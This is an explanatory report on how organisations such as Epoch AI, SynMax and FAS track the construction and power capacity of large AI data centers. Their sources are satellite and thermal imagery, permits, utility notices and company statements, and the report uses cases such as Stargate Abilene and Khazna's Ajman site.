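# Tracking the construction of large AI data centers from public announcements and satellite images, and how reliable the results are

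## AI data centers and the organisations that track them

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of the largest sites, treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. The largest data centers can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Companies disclose little about how far construction has got, so several organisations estimate it from satellite images, permits and company statements.

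### What a site contains

The computing happens on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design. The chips sit in servers, which are housed in tall cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about a tenth of that. Builders pack the chips tightly so that data can move quickly between them.

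Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and fans alone cannot remove it fast enough. Liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Some sites use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigerators whose fans pull outdoor air over the coils. Chillers use less water but more electricity.

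Data centers usually draw power from the grid through a substation, a yard of transformers and cables beside the buildings. Some developers add on-site power, often gas turbines, because a grid connection can take years. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails; the plans for one data center that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them. The cooling units, generators and substation are all outdoors, so satellite images can show a lot about a data center even though its computers are hidden inside.

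### The units

IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, meaning the chips, the rest of each server, and the network switches between servers. For example, each of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene in Texas has an estimated 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The developer Crusoe built the data center, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

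Total facility power includes cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion as well as the IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 147 MW for one Abilene building. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, which is about 1.43 for this building. Without evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that build and run very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else. The industry's ordinary PUE compares energy actually used over a period and tends to be a little lower than the peak ratio. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

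Computing capacity needs a separate unit from power because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. An Abilene building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. Epoch AI converts these to 127,000 H100e, or about 2.5 H100e per chip.

Developers report either IT power or total facility power, and don't always specify which. Vantage, the developer of another OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW) of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the same site at about 2 GW because it reports total facility power. Comparing Vantage's figure with another site's total facility power would understate the Shackelford County site's power by about 30%.

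### Why sites open building by building

Large sites open in phases. Each building can start operating once its own cooling, chips and power supply are ready, and the site's power supply is also built in stages. At Abilene, a 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, while the 1 GW substation for the rest was still unfinished in September 2025. According to Epoch AI's dates, waiting for the whole campus would have left about $3.9 billion worth of building and hardware idle for thirteen months at the first building alone.

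| Date (Epoch AI's estimate) | Buildings operational | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

"Operational" means that Epoch AI judges the chips to be in place and ready for use. The evidence differs between rows. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated their dates by assuming they would take about as long to finish as an earlier building had.

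### Four meanings of "capacity"

A headline about a "1 GW data center" can refer to a plan, a building site, installed machines or the electricity being used.

Announced capacity is what a developer or customer intends to build. Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells data on energy and infrastructure projects, counted 190 GW of announced capacity at 777 sites worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Sightline's figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). At that pace, 190 GW would take about thirty years. The pace is rising, but plans also change. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of total facility power, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site instead. An announcement may also combine a campus's final size with the much earlier opening date of its first phase. The developer Cloudburst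 announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) points out that some public estimates listed the full 1.2 GW for that year.

Estimates of capacity under construction differ widely. Sightline Climate found about 5 GW under construction out of the 16 GW due to open in 2026. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* reports 23.1 GW under construction worldwide, at 831 sites. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Sightline's 5 GW excludes capacity due after 2026 and sites below 50 MW, whereas BloombergNEF's sites average 28 MW. Definitions may not explain all of the gap, because Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction.

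Installed capacity, which Epoch AI reports as "current IT power", is the power the equipment on site could draw if it all ran at once. A building can look complete for months before its computers run. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported four Abilene buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running at the site, equivalent to two buildings, and Epoch AI now says the second pair became operational in late May. The satellite-monitoring company SynMax describes a smaller case in its *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025). A drone recorded two Amazon buildings of 29 MW each in Ashburn, Virginia, where crews were still testing the backup generators. SynMax judged the buildings complete but not fully operational.

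Epoch AI estimates that data centers use an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and equipment needs maintenance. The summary on its hub could confuse readers because it describes the largest site as "drawing 1,246 MW", although that figure is the site's capacity.

### Who wants the numbers

Public information on these sites is often incomplete or opaque, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. People who forecast AI progress want to know how much computing a company will have, and when, since that limits the size of the models it can train. Based on trends in late 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest training run two years later to need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips. Governments want to know which countries can host such capacity. Energy planners have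 a more immediate need for accurate forecasts. According to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, utilities in some regions pay power generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so an inflated forecast can raise household bills before any data center is built.

### The trackers

Epoch AI opened its database on 4 November 2025 with 13 sites in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The database focuses on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started. Anyone can download the data for free and reuse it with credit. Each site's page also explains the reasoning behind its dates, so outsiders can notice changes like the one at Abilene.

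Epoch AI's money comes mainly from philanthropy. Its *Our funding* page lists $2.74 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in March 2026 specifically for the data center tracker, and $22.7 million from the same funder for general support in October. Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, investors and governments. Its clients include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it tracks the data centers of OpenAI and of Google DeepMind's parent company. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These are real interests, but readers can consider them alongside the published data.

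SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities belonging to over 200 companies, with historical data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. Its analysts use property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, which they read partly with image-recognition software. The firm sells the model to hyperscalers, chip suppliers and investors as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates. Newsletter subscribers do not get the workbook. The public sees only selected charts and cases in articles, including forecasts that the firm itself has picked out as successes.

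SynMax sells satellite monitoring to energy traders, utilities, developers and lenders. Its service for power plants and data centers, Vulcan, checks sites with weekly satellite and drone imagery. Another firm, IIR Energy, supplies the list of projects, with their owners and expected start-up dates. SynMax gives each project it watches a construction status: none, identified, confirmed or completed. In December 2025 it was monitoring nearly 200 GW, more than 95% of the capacity on IIR's list, but that percentage doesn't account for sites IIR has missed. SynMax sends its reports to subscribers and has later published some, such as a thermal drone survey of Abilene in *Vulcan Weekly Research*, to attract new clients.

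Sightline Climate starts with announced projects and looks for evidence that they have moved past the announcement stage. Its clients include investors and large utilities such as Southern Company and NextEra. It publishes headline findings and keeps the underlying datasets for paying clients. Its best-known finding, that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would probably not open that year, appeared in the press release for its new newsletter.

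All three companies profit from the idea that announcements cannot be trusted without expert help. SynMax tells prospective buyers that announcements, grid-connection queues and data center plans "all overstate what will exist". Knuhtsen and colleagues criticized the estimates behind the Sightline headline as "vibe-coded", meaning thrown together with an AI coding tool, in an article where they repeatedly recommend SemiAnalysis's own model. These claims may still be right, and some come with dated photographs, but when two companies disagree, an outsider cannot check their private datasets to see which is correct.

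The trackers also define the boundaries of a site differently. *Data Centers 2026*, published by the newsletter Data Center Richness in early 2026, compared two rankings of the largest sites. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of campuses linked by fast networks as well as single campuses. It put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, fourth. Epoch AI ranked each campus separately and listed New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW.

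### The present size of Epoch AI's dataset

On 30 November 2026 the hub listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. If average use is 60 to 80% of that total, the sites draw about 12 to 16 GW. The hub previously listed 13 sites, but much of the growth since then reflects wider coverage, so it does not measure how fast the industry is building. Epoch AI estimates that the database now covers just under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

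SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis ranked first with 1,246 MW of IT power, followed by New Carlisle with 1,037 MW, Abilene with 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio with 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta with 636 MW.

Three days earlier, on 27 November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW. New Carlisle ranked first because Colossus 2 was listed at only 946 MW, and Prometheus was not in the top five. Colossus 2 and Prometheus together gained at least 500 MW over those three days, which was most of the increase in the overall total. That gain reflects the timing of Epoch AI's updates more than construction over those days. The new order is also uncertain, because Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a margin of a factor of 1.4 either way for about 80% of its IT power estimates.

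## Finding a site and following its construction in satellite images

### From a news report to a location

Epoch AI usually reads about a data center before looking for it in satellite images. Its leads come from company announcements, news outlets, social media posts, other firms' databases and its own earlier list of large GPU clusters, which already included Stargate Abilene. The data provider Aterio reported Crusoe's Goodnight data center, and the *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's sites in Mississippi.

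A lead may name only a city or a county, so the next step is to search the area by hand. In the Mississippi case, Epoch AI's researchers had read that some of the Amazon sites were in Madison County. They searched much of the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could have been data centers. They compared these with an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had already identified, and the resemblance convinced them. Such comparisons work because large companies reuse their designs, so they would help less with a developer's first site.

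If the satellite images don't show the site, the researchers go back to documents and use AI tools to look for one with a more exact address, often a permit.

Some finds are accidental. While Epoch AI was looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same area. Such finds add sites near those already on the list, but they do little to locate data centers in regions where nobody has a lead.

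Searching without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. Software can already detect buildings in free satellite images, the subject of *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026), but detecting data centers automatically is still mostly a concept, according to FAS. It would need a large set of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

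*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, notes that sales records and similar documents can trace most chips to an owner without locating the building that houses them. The number of candidate buildings is also uncertain. The survey cites a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW.

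### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main hall of a data center and a modern warehouse are both very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so analysts tell them apart by what surrounds them. According to FAS, a building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for a combination of external cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

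Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large round fan openings, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers and have many small fans in a grid. Analysts need to tell the two apart because each type requires a different formula for estimating megawatts from the fans. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

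Backup generators appear as narrower rectangles in regular rows along the sides of the building. They have no fans on top, and their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.

A substation in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. The boxes are transformers, which change the voltage. A switchyard looks similar but only redirects power, so it generally has no transformers. In China, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, builders often put the substation indoors, so the cables coming out of the building may be the only visible sign of it.

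All of these signs can mislead. A substation next to a data hall may serve other customers, and a site that buys its electricity from a distant power plant will have no main generators of its own. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. The standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

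Recognising an *AI* data center is also harder than recognising a data center of any kind. The newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which may make a building look distinctive from the outside. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some H100s can run on air cooling, and that an operator could probably hide the difference in cooling equipment. Epoch AI partly avoids the problem by focusing on sites that opened in 2024 or later, when companies were building specifically for AI.

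### What the pictures show and what they cost

Most of the images are electro-optical, meaning the satellite records reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites are the main free source of images. Their instrument records 13 wavelength bands, four with 10-metre pixels and the rest with 20- or 60-metre pixels, according to *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*. Anyone may use the images for any purpose, including commercial ones. Epoch AI finds that low-resolution images of a site are available roughly every three days.

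Sentinel-2's 10-metre resolution is enough to follow the construction of a building but not to make out the equipment around it. A site with a footprint of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels, so cleared land and new roofs stand out. Epoch AI has also used these images to measure the land area of three campuses, including Abilene. But the cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha have fans 5.5 metres across, less than the width of one pixel. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. Chiller fans are smaller, and FAS says they are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres, though it considers 50-centimetre images good enough to identify a site's main features.

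Pictures that sharp usually cost money. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor are among the main sellers, and prices range from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A recent high-resolution image of one site can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI mostly buys through SkyWatch, a marketplace where customers can order an existing picture or pay for a satellite to take a new one. Epoch AI also uses aerial photographs from Vexcel. Google Earth offers sharp pictures for free, but only for the dates in its archive.

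At an illustrative $500 per image, buying a new image of each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's hub every month would cost about $600,000 a year. Coverage is therefore patchy. For Google's Omaha site, where land clearing began in November 2021, Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images, the latest from 13 May 2026.

Cloud and smoke can also hide a site. FAS thinks satellites pass over often enough for a buyer to get a usable image eventually, though it considers cloud a significant barrier in very rainy regions.

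The gaps between clear images limit how precisely anyone can date an event. If a roof is missing in one image and present in the next, builders finished it between those dates. In good weather, Sentinel-2 can narrow that window to a few days. Dating the arrival of a row of chillers requires sharp commercial images from before and after, and those may be months apart.

### The stages of construction

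FAS divides construction into eight stages, from site clearing to commissioning, when crews test the equipment and bring it into use. The table combines these into six.

| Stage | What an image can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare soil, new roads, fenced yards | The type of building, and whether work will continue |
| Layout and foundations | Outlines of buildings, then slabs | The final number of buildings |
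| Steel frame | Metal supports standing on the slab | When the building will be weatherproof |
| Roof and outer walls | A closed building | Progress on everything inside |
| Cooling, generators and substation | Equipment that an analyst can count | Whether the racks contain chips |
| Commissioning | Moving fans, staff cars, fewer construction vehicles | How many chips are running |

Early construction is easy to see in satellite images, but it is hard to tell what will be built. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* describes two black outlines on the ground at the site in Sines, Portugal, that suggest two new buildings, and more land clearing further east. The outlines give a rough idea of what will be built next, but the cleared land could hold any number of halls, or stay empty for some time. Companies can also pause a project after construction starts, as Microsoft did in January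 2025 with the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

The interior of a data center is visible from above only until the roof goes on. FAS suggests that an analyst with an image of the foundations might be able to estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold, and from that its capacity. This requires a sharp image from the right few weeks. Archives are useful because a satellite may have photographed the site before anyone was interested in it.

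Once the roof is complete, crews still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network, which satellite images can't show. The trackers therefore assume a fixed delay between the roof's completion and the first operation. If the cooling or power equipment hasn't appeared by the end of that delay, Epoch AI postpones its estimate until there is evidence of both. Missing equipment is stronger evidence than visible equipment, because a building without cooling can't run a large AI cluster, whatever its owner has announced, while one with all its chillers may still be empty.

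### The Ajman data center, date by date

FAS used this sequence to check statements by Khazna Data Centers about its site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, for a total of 100 MW. FAS relied on free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

The first picture, from 3 May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary white storage units, with a housing development under construction to the east. Khazna had not yet announced anything, and an analyst could not have told from the yards alone what would be built there.

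On 14 October 2024 a Sentinel-2 image showed the site's perimeter and a dark brown line inside it. Khazna announced the project the next day and said it had broken ground. FAS judges this claim accurate because the dark line indicated that crews had disturbed the soil. A sharper image from 16 November showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

In the October announcement, Khazna also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. FAS calls this schedule aggressive because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

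On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground in the eastern part. Later images make it very unlikely that crews finished the structures in the 18 days between that image and the announcement. On 28 May and 10 June, crews were laying pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark base layer. The thin metal supports on top of the foundations did not look nearly complete until 22 August, and the eastern end of the main building was still exposed foundation then.

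The images contradict Khazna's claim as it would ordinarily be read, but FAS notes that Khazna may have used "steel structures" to mean something other than those metal supports. FAS also describes the press release as "optimistic or strategically timed", which is a guess about motive that the images neither support nor contradict.

The same April update gave December 2026 as the new completion date for the "initial project phase". That is 26 months after the groundbreaking, and FAS considers it much more realistic. The size of the delay depends on which dates are compared. December 2026 is about 15 months or more after the third quarter of 2025, the earlier date for starting operation, but this compares the start of operation with the completion of a phase. The completion date moved by roughly eleven months, from about January to December 2026. The true delay is longer if the initial phase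 covers only part of the campus.

A final Sentinel-2 image, from 13 November 2025, shows significant progress on the roof. The period in which the data center was originally due to open had ended six weeks earlier.

FAS suggests that marketing may have more influence on the dates companies give early in a project, and that companies may revise those dates as work advances. One site, Ajman, is weak evidence for that. It better supports the narrower point that free satellite images can be enough to check a claim about something as large as a steel frame.

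### The objection that pictures reveal little about computing

In late 2024 Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary, they said that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are hard to determine from an image.

FAS concedes that electro-optical images can't show GPUs or anything else indoors, but says they are still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for making broad estimates of capacity. The report's author also worked on Epoch AI's image analysis, and so had a stake in the answer. Still, the Ajman case supports the claim about construction progress fairly well.

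Satellite images can give only a broad estimate of a data center's capacity. For Colossus 1, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. That is precise enough to tell a very large site from a medium-sized one, but not to rank two large sites of similar size.

Heim and Pilz are right about chips, and the trackers' own practice supports them. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had bought by the time a building opened, and otherwise relies on a company's statement. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs were operational at one site. The note's evidence was earlier posts by Musk and gas turbines that looked connected, with little construction around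 them. The image helped with the timing, but a view of turbines could not have revealed the model of chip.

Much of the disagreement comes from sources addressing different questions. Heim and Pilz were asking about the proliferation of computing power, including at unannounced sites that an owner may want to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers one such case, in which a government splits its computing between many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to notice from its power supply. The report therefore favours tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards, while still monitoring data center construction. FAS also recommends using satellite images as only one part of any system for verifying AI agreements.

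Epoch AI and the commercial trackers have an easier task. They mostly follow very large campuses, many of which the owners have publicised, to see how far construction has progressed.

### Signs that a finished building is running

Satellite images can give some indication of power consumption, the third item on Heim and Pilz's list. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured marks in an image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports such marks on many of the cooling fans at a Meta site in Utah, along with cars parked at the building entrances. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence that the first two buildings are operational, and lists the site at 133 MW of IT power.

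At another Meta site, in Alabama, the signs that the computers were running were weaker. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes coloured marks on only a few of the first building's fans, while construction equipment and unfinished ground surrounded the second building. Epoch AI concluded that the site was in its final phase of construction and still listed it at 0 MW. Crews also run fans when they test cooling equipment, so a few moving fans don't show that the computers are working.

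Vehicles are weaker evidence. *The Unseen Progress* describes how SynMax's analysts compared old and new images of a Google campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, locating parking lots and identifying vehicles from subtle changes in colour. FAS cautions that vehicles at a completed site show only that staff are probably there. Continuing construction also doesn't prove that a site is idle. At Colossus 1, FAS found an open lot that was probably used for storage or construction while the data center was already operating.

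Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can work at night, though cloud still blocks their view. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. It has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which FAS describes as uniquely high for a thermal satellite.

Each SatVu thermal image covers 16 square kilometres, enough for a whole campus, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). Customers can look for when chillers and substations warm up, and see whether this has happened across the site or in only one part. That would help with buildings that look complete for months before their computers start, because a warm chiller or transformer is evidence that equipment is drawing power.

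SatVu's published example is a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports the company's statement that some of the site's chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear active and others dormant. SatVu (2025) released the picture in December 2025 and described the activity in it as "near-real-time". But HotSat-2 was not yet in orbit, and the camera on HotSat-1 had failed in 2023, so the picture was probably about two years old. It shows what the sensor can distinguish, but not how quickly SatVu can detect that a data center has opened.

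Frequent coverage will need more satellites. Payload, a space-industry publication, reports that SatVu eventually wants a constellation that can revisit a place 20 times a day. FAS lists thermal images of operating data centers as a subject for future research. It expects useful signs of activity to be visible at a resolution of 3.5 metres but did not test this.

Drones can get much closer than satellites, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine when a data center is operating and to identify the exact types of cooling and power equipment. Ordinary aircraft can do similar work. Photographs from a chartered flight revealed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1. Drone and aircraft flights have to be arranged separately for each site, whereas a satellite can photograph campuses in Texas and the Emirates without anyone travelling there.

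## What permits, utility records and company statements add

Documents can fill in much of what satellite images leave out, such as how many buildings a developer plans, who owns the site and how much power the utility has agreed to deliver. Their main weakness is that most describe what a company intended when it filed or spoke, and the plan may have changed since.

| Document | Who produces it | How binding it is | How it goes out of date |
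|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | Operator applies to a state or county regulator | Limits what may run, with no duty to install it | Developer changes or drops equipment |
| Building permit or filing | Owner or contractor | Approval covers the work; dates are estimates | Work runs early or late |
| Water permit | Developer or builder | Limits water use, discharge or runoff | Schedule or cooling design changes |
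| Tax-abatement agreement | Developer and local government | A contract; the developer can lose the tax break | The parties renegotiate, or the site changes hands |
| Utility or grid notice | Utility or grid operator | A supply contract binds, a request doesn't | Studies and approvals change the amount |
| Securities filing | Company that sells shares to the public | False statements carry legal liability | Contracts end between filings |
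| Executive's post | Anyone who chooses to | Hardly at all | Plans change, often without a correction |

### Permits and tax agreements

Air-quality permits are usually the most informative. Data centers in the United States normally need a permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and gas turbines need one too. According to Epoch AI, an application gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

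Permit applications may be filed under an unfamiliar company name. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, from infrastructureresearch, reports that a company called Abilene DC 1 LLC applied for the on-site gas plant at Abilene. Someone searching the state's records for Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI could easily miss that application.

A permit also doesn't show that the equipment has arrived. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent gas turbines, totalling about 1.2 GW, at the Southaven plant that powers Colossus 2. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, reports that none of them had arrived by mid-May. Cleanview instead counted 59 temporary turbines in satellite images, none of which the permit covered. Their capacity was about 1.3 GW, so an analyst using only the permit would have got the total roughly right but misidentified the turbines.

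Building filings are more useful for dates. One Texas filing for Abilene covers four data halls and an office, with an expected completion date of 24 December 2025. Epoch AI uses that date for the start of operation of the second building. Satellite images could only place the end of construction between 26 September and 15 January, a window of almost 16 weeks. The filing gives a single day, but this is less precise than it looks because the filer chose the date in advance. In another filing, Building 4 was due by late March 2026. At that point, the building looked complete but was not fully operational.

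Water permits can cover a site's cooling system or the rainwater that runs off the site during construction. A permit document for Google's Omaha data center lists the water flow through its cooling towers, which Epoch AI used to check its estimate of the towers' capacity. Runoff permits may include an end date for construction, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) puts completion of that site a year later than its permit does.

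Tax-abatement agreements, in which a local government lowers a developer's property tax, are occasionally useful. Epoch AI used one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. These agreements exist only where a developer has asked for a tax break. Sainz (2025) reports in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* that the city's mayor said xAI's project there had none. The building had a 15-year, 75% abatement earlier, but that was when it was an Electrolux factory.

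### Utilities, investors and executives

Utilities and grid operators sometimes publish how much power a new customer has requested. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers. A request still has to pass engineering studies and be approved, and then the substation has to be built.

The Memphis utility MLGW has been unusually open about each of these steps for xAI. An early fact sheet, *xAi Project Quick Facts*, described a plan to upgrade an old substation to 50 MW and supply another 100 MW through a new one. By the time of the utility's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), the old substation was supplying 8 MW and the new one 142 MW. The planned total of 150 MW was correct, but an estimate of the old substation's supply based on the fact sheet would have been about six times too high.

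A utility's statement can also rule out a source of power. In July 2025 MLGW (2025) said that it supplied only about 0.5 MW to the Colossus 2 address and was not powering the supercomputer. A month later, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers there, enough for roughly 200 MW of cooling, but its picture showed neither a substation nor turbines. The electricity came from the turbines at Southaven, just across the state line.

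Securities filings are mostly about money, but they can reveal contracts that companies had no other reason to publish. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in the registration document for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites, according to Cleanview. SpaceX also disclosed a purchase of mobile gas turbines for about $2 billion. Neither figure gives the number of megawatts running at a particular site. Statements to investors can be more specific, as when Oracle gave its 618 MW figure for six Abilene buildings on an earnings call.

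Executives' posts are the least formal of these sources, but they are sometimes the best evidence about chips. A post by Musk broke down the GPUs at Colossus 1 by type. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, or 230,000 in all. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use the whole site, it gave a similar figure of more than 220,000 GPUs. This supports Musk's figures for installed chips, but it is little evidence of how reliable he is about future dates.

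### Reading peak power from backup generators

A data center that has to keep running through a power cut needs enough generators for its computers and its cooling. If the operator has planned for this, an air permit gives a simple estimate:

Total facility power ≈ number of backup generators × capacity of each generator

For example, a permit for 60 generators of 2.5 MW each would suggest about 150 MW of total facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 107 MW of IT power. This estimate would be too high if some of the generators are spares, and too low if the operator backs up only part of the site. Epoch AI warns that partial backup is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

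One reason may be that AI training can tolerate interruptions. If the power fails during training, the operator loses some time but can resume from saved work, whereas a service answering users' questions stops working. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* notes that training doesn't need the same guarantees of continuous operation.

At Abilene, assuming that the gas turbines could back up the whole site would understate its planned power by more than a factor of three. According to Oracle (2025), the site's gas plant will eventually provide backup power in place of diesel generators. The permit application lists five turbines of 38 MW and five of 34.1 MW. Together they could supply about 360 MW, or 30% of the campus's planned total facility power of about 1.2 GW.

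Crusoe has also ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, and Cleanview suggests that most or all could go to Abilene. Together they could back up most of the campus. But Crusoe hasn't said where it will put them, and the match between the order and the size of the campus is weak evidence that they are meant for Abilene.

### Reconciling the estimates for Abilene

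Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total facility power of one Abilene building. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. It doesn't list the six in its methodology, but explains that some are direct reports of power capacity and others come from its cooling and chip models. Its pages on the Abilene site also refer to the substations, the gas turbines, a report by Crusoe, the air permit application and a profile by the builder Mortenson. This information is enough to reconstruct much of the comparison, though the results below may not match Epoch AI's six.

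| Evidence | Calculation | Total facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size of the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| IT power reported by Crusoe | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Number of GPUs | 105 MW of IT power × 1.4 | 147 MW |
| On-site gas turbines | 360 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 180 MW |

The GPU-based estimate starts from about 50,400 GPUs per building, close to the 50,000 that Crusoe disclosed. Each GPU can draw about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and the network, which gives 105 MW of IT power per building.

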